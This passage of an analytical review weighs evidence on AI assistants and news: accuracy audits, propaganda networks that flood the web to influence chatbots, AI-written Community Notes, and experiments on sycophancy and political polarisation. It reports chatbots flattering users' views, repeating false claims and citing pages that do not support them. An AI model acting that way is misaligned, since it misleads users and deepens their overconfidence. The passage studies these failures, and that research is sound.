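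Propagandists can try to create such conditions on purpose. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them AI-generated, to spread 207 false claims. That is about 17,000 articles per claim, far more than any person would read. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) argues that chatbots pick up falsehoods from websites that attract little human attention.

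If so, this weakens Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that extra misinformation does little harm because people have no attention to spare for it. An article that nobody visits can still reach the public if an assistant retrieves it or a company trains a model on it. But planted text doesn't seem to have a special advantage in AI answers. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned websites about as often as search engines linked to them.

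Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a false story than in those that succeeded. These sources may have caused the failures, or a lack of good reporting may have caused both the failures and the reliance on such sources. Assistants can also cite AI-generated articles that aren't intended as propaganda. In Graphite's study, AI-generated articles were slightly more common among the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited than among those in Google's results.

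### What journalists found wrong with AI answers

Together with the BBC, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of AI answers. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages against journalistic standards. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added value judgements that weren't in the source.

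*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports that journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the assistants' answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The study's headline overstates this result by saying that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, since a correct answer could count as having a significant issue if it gave no source.

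Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would fall from 45% to about 34%. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

A study that combines several standards can report a very high failure rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. The 36% is the more informative measure of factual accuracy, because people can disagree much more easily about whether an answer is biased than about whether it gives the right polling date.

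A different set of 30 questions could also have produced a much higher or lower overall rate of significant issues. Excluding sourcing issues, BBC/EBU found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The journalists also asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and the request added another way for answers to fail.

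The audit had no comparison group, such as search results or newspaper articles rated by the same rules, so its 20% figure for accuracy can't show whether people would be better informed without AI.

The BBC ran a similar test of the same four assistants in December 2024, so it could compare its own results over about six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). If the answers were independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval for this fall would be about 6 to 22 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to hide an improvement. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and chance could explain a difference of that size.

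These results describe GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the British charity Full Fact in October 2026, found fewer serious errors. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff compared the answers to 22 questions, some simple and some about contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers, with answers they had prepared. The chatbots were accurate on many of the questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive ones.

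The errors that remained were less dramatic but could still mislead people about their rights. Some answers presented an old policy or figure as current. Others presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout. Asking every day also showed that a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, which a single test can miss. If a chatbot gets a question right nine days in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of recording no error.

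The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, found a similar pattern when it compared AI answers about public services with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on specialised questions. The models rarely answered "I don't know".

### Did chatbots become more likely to repeat false claims?

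The best-known evidence that chatbots got worse comes from NewsGuard, which tests whether they repeat claims that its analysts have shown to be false. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online for each audit and write three prompts about each claim. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumes that it is true, and a "malign" prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Analysts then label each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it includes a warning to be cautious.

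In tests by NewsGuard (2025), chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, however, they stopped declining to answer, as companies connected them to live web search. The overall failure rate, which counts both refusals and false answers, fell from 49% to 35%.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
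| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Fewer refusals explain at least part of the rise from 18% to 35%. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and gave false information on 18% of all prompts, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered the remaining prompts equally well, the overall rate would have been 26%, which accounts for about half the rise. However, they probably refused the harder prompts. If they would have got 55% of those wrong, fewer refusals would explain the whole rise.

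Whether users were better off in 2025 depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. A refusal leaves someone who asks about a rumour roughly as well informed as before. Between August 2024 and August 2025, debunks rose by 14 percentage points and false answers by 17. If one false answer does as much harm as one debunk does good, the balance barely changed, since debunks exceeded false answers by 33 points in 2024 and 30 in 2025. If a false answer does more harm than a debunk does good, the earlier, more cautious chatbots were clearly better.

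Comparing two single months is also a poor way to judge a trend, because the rate of false answers swings widely between audits. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false answers among 330 in June 2025, or 28%. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at 20%, and it was 35% in August. The models can hardly have improved and then deteriorated that quickly. Each audit uses only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats on all three prompts adds ten percentage points. The rate was again just above 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The audits therefore don't show a clear improvement or decline since mid-2025.

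The average also combines two different harms. The innocent and leading prompts test whether an assistant would mislead someone who asks about a rumour, while the malign prompts test whether it would help someone write propaganda. A hypothetical chatbot that repeated false claims in response to 10% of innocent prompts, 25% of leading prompts and 70% of malign prompts would average 35%, yet it would rarely mislead a person who asked whether a story was true. NewsGuard defends the mixture on the grounds that people use chatbots in all three ways. This is a good reason to test all three, but it doesn't justify averaging the results.

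NewsGuard also chooses claims while they are still spreading, when reliable reporting may be scarce. Its tests therefore concentrate on data voids and provide little evidence of how assistants perform on settled subjects. The company supplies data that AI developers use as safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in the problem it measures.

### AI answers compared with search results

NPR and NewsGuard ran a test in July 2026 that included the missing comparison with search engines. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, but no malign prompts. They put the questions to the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States. NPR also collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of them displayed.

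The chatbots correctly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. This is some evidence that assistants don't simply accept whatever a question assumes, though it is only one example.

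To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR looked only at complete failures. An AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often. If anything, the measure favoured the search engines, because a page passed if it contained one good link, even if most people would have clicked on another.

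AI search summaries failed more often than ordinary search results. Google's AI Overviews debunked the false stories most of the time, Bing's summaries usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing displayed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. Even so, the overall finding matters because many more people see search summaries than use chatbots for news.

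The test measures how assistants respond to questions about foreign propaganda, but not how often people ask such questions. Google objected that these searches are "rare" and don't represent normal use. NPR also asked only in English, and answers can be worse in other languages. Some passing or partly correct answers could still mislead a hurried reader. Meta AI, for instance, repeated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

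*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured what people learned from chatbots. The researchers first surveyed 2,499 British adults around the general election of July 2024 and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote.

The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They researched two of these subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine before rating the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, mostly on the subjects people had researched. The improvement was nearly identical for chatbots and search engines, even when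 the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

These results are compatible with the error rates that journalists found. An answer with a wrong date may still correct a false belief about vaccines, and search engines also lead people to mistakes. The trials mostly tested assistants outside data voids, because reliable sources on climate change and vaccines are plentiful. The researchers also measured belief only in claims they had chosen beforehand, so they would not have noticed if a chatbot taught people something false about a different point.

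AISI lists other limits, including short sessions, few models and a single country. Still, its study is the most direct evidence on harm, because it measures an effect on people and has a comparison group. It counts against the claim that switching from search engines to chatbots makes people less informed about major political issues. It provides little evidence about breaking news, where the audits found most of the serious errors.

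### Do the cited pages support the answer?

AI answers often come with links, which should let readers check the answers. Xu and colleagues tested how well the links in Google's AI Overviews support the text. Between March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of searches phrased as questions.

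The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the pages that its overview cited. People checked a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with 98 of them. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported: 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages conflicted.

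The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. The researchers couldn't read posts and videos on sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which many overviews cite. If those posts and videos supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also counted as unsupported because the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it. The searches were also unusual, since about half were about sport. In health, 94.8% of claims were supported, a higher share than in most other subjects.

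This test measures whether the cited sources support an overview's claims, not whether the claims are true. An overview that accurately summarises a propaganda site would pass, while a correct fact with the wrong link would fail. Using better sources may not prevent unsupported claims, because the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the overview represented them faithfully. The sources were more credible on average than the full first page of search results, but slightly less credible than the first three links, which people may be more likely to read.

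Failure rates look much lower when counted per claim than per answer. Only 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. A typical overview makes about a dozen claims, so if the unsupported ones had been scattered at random, roughly three-quarters of overviews would have contained one. Instead, they were concentrated in some overviews, and in 205 overviews fewer than half of the claims had support. Similar choices about how to count failures explain much of the disagreement between the audits.

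| Test | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | Election answer that fails on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overview with at least one unsupported claim | 58% |
| BBC/EBU | News answer with any significant issue | 45% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | Election answer with at least one factual error | 36% |
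| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Response that repeats a false claim, including after malign prompts | 35% |
| NPR | Chatbot answer that doesn't fully debunk a false story | about 25% |
| BBC/EBU | News answer with a significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single claim that the cited pages don't support | 11% |

Some statements have no link to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical questions, identified 24,060 statements. Only 12,175 of them, about half, could be scored against a cited page. Google had attached no citation to some of the others, and for the rest the researchers could not recover every cited page. A parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head received an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Readers would have to open every link to discover this, and the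 convenience of a summary is that they don't have to. (A reader who doesn't click also brings the publisher no visit.)

### AI-written fact-checks

The abilities that let an assistant answer questions also let it write corrections. Since September 2025, AI accounts have written Community Notes on X, where volunteers rate them by the same rules as notes from people. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes in the first seven months, or 7.4% of the total. Their share reached 12.7% in March 2026. People kept writing about as many notes as before, so the AI notes seem to have increased the number of corrections.

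X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes beneath the posts they corrected, compared with 8.9% of the human notes. AI wrote 13.9% of all the notes that X displayed. Most notes of either kind never get a verdict, because too few volunteers rate them or only one political side finds them helpful. Based on the published rates, about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received one. Raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes that received a verdict and 68.5% of the human ones.

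This doesn't prove that AI writes better notes, because people and AI accounts write about different posts. Human volunteers can write about any post, and they flag a lot of cryptocurrency spam. X opens a post to AI writers only after enough users have reported it as possibly misleading, so AI accounts work on posts that already look like good candidates for a note.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) removed much of this difference by comparing notes on the same posts. The researchers built an AI note writer that searched the web and X for evidence, and ran it for three months. It published 1,614 notes, and other users wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 people.

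Raters scored the AI notes higher than human notes on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The estimated advantage was about 0.10 among politically neutral raters, almost the same among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Raters also more often described the AI notes as neutral in language and well sourced. X labels these notes as AI-written, so the result can't come from raters mistaking them for human work.

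Yet X displayed only 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts. The AI notes usually arrived later, because the AI writer had to wait for users to report a post, and they received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. X's scoring system holds back notes with few ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

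Together, the two studies suggest that much of the gap R Street found between AI and human notes is due to the choice of posts. X displayed 18% of the human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's sample. That is about twice the rate for human notes in general, and the same as the rate for AI notes in R Street's data. AI writers do at least as well as volunteers, but probably not twice as well.

Raters judged whether notes were helpful, and neither study independently checked whether they were true. A calm, well-sourced note could still be wrong, although raters can follow its links. Delays also limit how much good notes can do. The median time to a verdict was about six hours for both AI and human notes, and people who see a post before the verdict see no correction.

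The AI notes also depended on people having investigated the subject first. The sources they cited most included Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Li and Bakker found that their writer did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* similarly found that chatbots checked claims better when researchers connected them to a curated database of evidence. Most of the claims in that study were old, and its researchers expect worse results on breaking news.

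Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage over human volunteers on posts about AI-generated content. There may be no article about a new fake image for an AI to find, so it has to examine the image itself. Chatbots can also make mistakes about real footage. Full Fact found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

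## Does AI polarise people or draw them together?

An AI assistant could give only accurate answers and still divide people, for example by telling each side just the facts that favour it. In experiments, chatbots have both pushed political views apart and brought them closer together, depending largely on the researchers' instructions. Chatbots instructed to agree with people made their attitudes more extreme, while several that challenged people or spoke for the other party had the opposite effect. There is much less evidence about the chatbots most people use, which are given neither instruction.

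### How AI could drive people apart

People can get one-sided answers by asking one-sided questions. If a town is closing its swimming pool, a supporter might ask an assistant how much money the closure will save, while an opponent asks how it will affect children's health. Both get accurate answers that give them a new argument for what they already thought. Search engines have the same weakness, but people write to chatbots in full sentences, which leave more room for opinion than keywords.

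Sycophancy could also drive people apart. Researchers have used the word for several kinds of behaviour, as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. These include accepting false claims, endorsing what a user did in a personal quarrel, supporting a user's political views and failing to question how a user has framed a problem. A model could do one of these without the others, so a finding about relationship advice may not apply to politics.

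Personalisation could make the problem worse over time. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) describes how chatbots often move closer to a user's views over long conversations, as they learn which responses the user likes. Fortune (2025) reported that Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, suggested it could be better for a chatbot to start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and adapt it during the conversation.

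People could also choose chatbots by their politics, as many choose newspapers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes to test five mainstream chatbots and two overtly political ones. Only Grok had changed much in response to Washington's shifting politics. But newer models on conservative social media sites were beginning to divide the market, and most chatbots' safeguards against taking sides were easy to get round.

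Brady and Finkel argue in the Miami Herald that a chatbot company that depends on advertising wants people to keep coming back, and that people rarely come back to be challenged. They expect such a company's chatbot to flatter users' beliefs and make users more contemptuous of anyone who disagrees with them.

### Why AI might draw people together

The journalist Dylan Matthews and the philosopher Dan Williams expect AI to bring people's views closer together. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes diverging media, which expose people to more varied accounts of reality, from converging media, which give them more similar ones. His examples of diverging media are the printing press and social media. His main example of converging media is American television in the 1960s, when about 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three news programmes.

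Matthews thinks chatbots draw people's views together because companies train them on very similar text. A chatbot that has no information about its users also gives them all much the same answer. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Grok, which Musk's own company makes, contradicted this claim in its replies to users of X. Matthews found that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

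Williams calls chatbots "technocratising", meaning that they return influence to experts after social media shifted it towards popular opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word to his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. His argument is partly about money. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him as saying that AI companies hope to profit from selling expert-level intelligence, and that partisan or misleading answers would hinder this. Such answers also carry legal risks and could damage a company's reputation.

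Vox gives the example of a law firm, which won't pay for a model that misreports case law, however entertaining its mistakes are. A company would struggle to build a model that is careful at work but flatters people at home, because it is hard to add bias in one place without harming performance in the other. Social media companies don't face this problem, because they earn money from attention whether or not a post is true.

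People may also find it easier to accept a correction from a chatbot. It doesn't lose patience, can answer every follow-up question and usually replies in private, so the user can admit a mistake without losing status. Vox cites the experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. It also describes a study of more than 1.6 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity, another chatbot. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a few. Outside X, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

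Agreement about facts would remove only some political disagreement. Two residents can agree on what a town pool costs and how many people use it, and still disagree about whether the town should pay for it. It is also uncertain whether commercial incentives will make chatbots accurate for everyone, since companies can sell accuracy to law firms while competing for everyone else's attention. Vox suggests that a company struggling to win business customers might deliberately make its chatbot more sycophantic.

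Neither writer claims to have settled the question. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots. Matthews's biggest doubt is about sycophancy, although he suspects it leads to delusions only in a minority of users, after long conversations.

Convergence could also be harmful if everyone converged on a mistake or an injustice. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of the broadcaster CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for speaking up for civil rights protesters in Alabama. Economists have also modelled how balanced AI answers could make other media more partisan.

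### Changing a view and becoming surer of it

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a sycophantic chatbot would make someone's position more extreme. Political positions run from −1 to 1, and the moderate view, m, is 0. A user at position x hears an answer that mixes the moderate view with her own:

answer = (1 − s) × m + s × x

Here s is the chatbot's sycophancy. At 0 it ignores her opinion, and at 1 it repeats it back to her. She then moves a fraction k of the way towards the answer:

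new position = x + k × (answer − x)

Suppose she starts at 0.8, s is 0.75 and k is 0.2. The chatbot's answer is at 0.6, so she moves to 0.76. Without sycophancy, she would have moved to 0.64. Sycophancy here weakens the chatbot's moderating effect but doesn't make her more extreme. She becomes more extreme only if s is greater than 1, which means the chatbot's answer is more extreme than her view, perhaps because it supplies new arguments for her side.

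The result changes if the chatbot's own position is extreme. Suppose two opponents at 0.8 and −0.8 use partisan chatbots with positions of 1 and −1, and s and k are the same as before. The opponents move to 0.81 and −0.81, so the gap between them grows from 1.60 to 1.62. If both instead use a single chatbot with a slant of 0.3, they move to 0.775 and −0.745, and the gap shrinks to 1.52. A slanted chatbot that everyone uses can therefore bring people together while biasing them all in one direction, whereas chatbots with opposite slants can drive people apart if each side picks the one that favours it.

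The model leaves out certainty, which can rise even when a position stays the same. Suppose a resident is 60% sure that closing the pool is a mistake. An assistant gives her three arguments against the closure, and she assumes each was twice as likely to turn up if she is right as if she is wrong. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 12, which makes her 92% sure. But an assistant that looks only for arguments on her side would have found three whether or not she was right, so she has no good reason to be surer than before.

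*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this idea mathematically and tests it. Participants tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary GPT chatbot had the same effect as one told to confirm the participant's guess. Random sequences that fitted the true rule were more useful, because some of them contradicted what participants expected. The task was not political, but the result is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can be sycophantic without being told to.

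United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model, in which even a perfectly rational user can become overconfident. The user shares a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user becomes confident enough to propose a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. The cycle then repeats.

### Do people ask a chatbot more one-sided questions?

An early experiment found that people searched in a more one-sided way with a chatbot than with a conventional search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement). Participants used either the search engine or one of two chatbots built on GPT-4, only one of which gave its sources. All three systems searched the same balanced set of 47 documents.

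The researchers labelled each query as favouring the participant's existing view, opposing it or neither. The share of favouring queries exceeded the share of opposing ones by 1.5 percentage points for the search engine, 15.0 for the chatbot without sources and 16.2 for the chatbot with sources. One participant told a chatbot that American college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy" and asked whether that was the real issue, a question few people would type into a search box.

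The gap in one-sided queries amounts to only about half a query per person, because people made just three or four queries each. Search engine users could also be selective about which articles they opened, and on average they clicked on 4.5 links to articles that supported their view and 3.3 to articles that opposed it. Chatbot users couldn't choose articles in this way, but they spent longer reading answers that agreed with them (117 seconds) than answers that disagreed (79 seconds). Counting one-sided queries leaves out both habits, so it may exaggerate the difference between chatbots and search engines.

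Attitudes also barely moved in any group, and participants' essays were equally one-sided whichever system they had used. However, the groups differed when they then read two new articles, one supporting their side and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, search engine users agreed with the supporting article 0.8 points more than with the opposing one. For chatbot users, the gap was 1.8 or 1.9 points.

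In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that favoured their view and others one that opposed it. Among people whose chatbot favoured their view, the share of queries supporting that view exceeded the share opposing it by 43 percentage points, compared with 16 for a neutral chatbot and 12 for the opposing one. Their attitudes also moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, on a six-point scale, while those of the neutral group didn't change. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the comparison wasn't fully randomised because the neutral group came from the first experiment.

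The hostile chatbot made people's essays more balanced but had little other effect. Participants recognised that it was biased against them, yet they rated the friendly chatbot as hardly more biased than the neutral one. If people don't notice a bias in their favour, they have no reason to correct for it.

### What happens when a chatbot agrees with everything

Larger experiments with newer models found clearer effects on attitudes. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. As Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, participants briefly discussed a subject such as gun control, abortion or immigration with a chatbot that either validated or questioned their view. A control group discussed cats and dogs. Everyone rated their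 position and their certainty about it before and after the conversation.

Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

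The third experiment separated flattery from information. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts caused most of the effect on users' extremity and certainty, while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the simple model above, in which repeating a user's view can't make her more extreme but giving her new arguments for it can. So training a chatbot to flatter less might not help much if it still selected facts to suit the user.

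*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that a more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty by 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations in decisions that had little to do with politics. The ordinary version moderated people's decisions. Those who leaned towards a higher answer moved down after chatting with it, and those who leaned towards a lower one moved up.

The best-known study of sycophancy concerns personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when these involved deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair the relationship.

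An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives more detail on two experiments. In one, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those with a non-sycophantic one. In the other, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single response, and the difference was about 62%.

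Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues showed that sycophancy increases affective polarisation. It could, since someone who feels wholly in the right about a quarrel with a neighbour may feel the same about a quarrel with a party. But Cheng and colleagues didn't measure political attitudes or feelings about parties. Ibrahim and colleagues also studied close relationships, though they followed people for three weeks, far longer than most experiments on sycophancy.

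### A simulation that found moderation

The strongest claim that ordinary chatbots moderate political views comes from the *Financial Times*, a British newspaper. In March 2026, Burn-Murdoch reported in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that all the leading chatbots he tested nudged people away from extreme positions. He used 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. According to Hvylya, each chatbot discussed each topic several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these simulated users had no background information, and the others had political views based on survey data.

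Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. Most simulated users therefore moved slightly right with Grok and slightly left with the others. But hardliners on both sides moved towards the centre on average, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

The British online magazine UnHerd (2026) objects that no real people took part in Burn-Murdoch's simulation. To calculate a simulated user's new position, he averaged the user's first opinion and the chatbot's response, with weights of 80% and 20%. He cited a large experiment on AI persuasion published in *Science* to support this. But UnHerd points out that the experiment tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and doesn't show that people move a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot tells them.

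The simulation uses the same averaging rule as the simple model above, with k set to 0.2. This rule partly determines the result in advance. A simulated user at the very end of the scale can only stay there or move inwards, because no answer can lie further out. The rule also doesn't account for certainty. The simulation is useful evidence that chatbots' answers are usually more moderate than hardliners' opinions, but it can't show how real hardliners react to those answers.

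UnHerd also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which is too harsh. He says his results hold after allowing for it, and he reports what happened when chatbots had information about a user's politics. But simulated conversations on topics chosen by a researcher are a limited test. Real users ask their own questions, often leading ones, and some have months of earlier conversations for the chatbot to draw on.

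### Chatbots that argue or speak for the other side

Experiments with real people have shown that a well-designed conversation can reduce polarisation, at least briefly. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, report five studies with 3,960 American partisans. They instructed chatbots to speak as a typical member of the other party, because many people avoid talking to real ones. On average, participants were willing to spend 9.7 minutes thinking about their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation about immigration with a human opponent, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid one with a chatbot.

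In another of the studies, Democrats spent ten minutes with a chatbot that spoke as a Republican about environmental policy. They then rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among people who had chatted with an AI about cats and dogs or played a video game.

The chatbot seems to have worked mainly by correcting exaggerated beliefs. Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. The chatbot underestimated it too, giving answers that averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale when real Republicans averaged 3.7. But it was closer to the truth than the Democrats were, so they still learned from it. A chatbot that exaggerated more than its users could make their beliefs less accurate.

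The chats also had some effect on behaviour. After chatting about immigration with an opposing chatbot, 67% of participants chose a real conversation with a political opponent over three minutes of thinking about death, compared with 61% of the control group. In a study with a follow-up, the effect on warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations right after the conversation to 0.05 a week later, too small to distinguish from zero. Combining two of the studies gave a small remaining effect of 0.12.

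Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether conversations reduce polarisation by surprising people. They had 1,983 American adults discuss an issue with a chatbot that claimed to belong to the participant's own party or the other one, and agreed or disagreed with them. They measured affective polarisation as the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties. This gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations.

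Compared with people who had talked to an agreeing member of their own party, the gap was 5.3 points smaller for those who had talked to an agreeing opponent, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. The gap was also 3.1 points smaller for those who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party, but mainly because they felt colder towards their own party. Both results count as less polarisation, although only the first looks like better relations between the parties.

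Participants also thought the two parties disagreed less about the issue, but their own positions didn't change. At least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared. The comparison group had also talked to a chatbot, but one that took their side, so some of the original difference could have come from that chatbot making people more partisan.

Other experiments did change people's positions. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue against 1,035 people's most polarised views. Participants held less extreme views afterwards than people who had discussed something non-political. When the chatbot also asked questions and acknowledged other opinions, participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them.

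*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports the largest and most durable effect. In the first of two experiments with representative samples of Americans, AI persuasion reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month. The experiments covered the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. The results may differ from Kim and colleagues' because Walter's AI tried to change people's opinions on an issue, and the effect of an argument may last longer than a friendly feeling.

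When people's attitudes change after arguing with a chatbot, the chatbot may not always be the cause. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or by writing an essay alone. Overall, the chatbot was no better than the essay at reducing affective polarisation. People who defended their own view against the chatbot's opposing arguments shifted their positions more than those who defended theirs in an essay, but they also ended up less supportive of democratic norms. Only 58 people wrote essays, so all these comparisons are imprecise.

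| Study | What the chatbot did | Kind of polarisation and change | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Favoured the participant's view | Attitude: slight rise | Measured right after the search |
| Rathje and colleagues | Agreed with the participant | Attitude: rise | Measured right after the chat |
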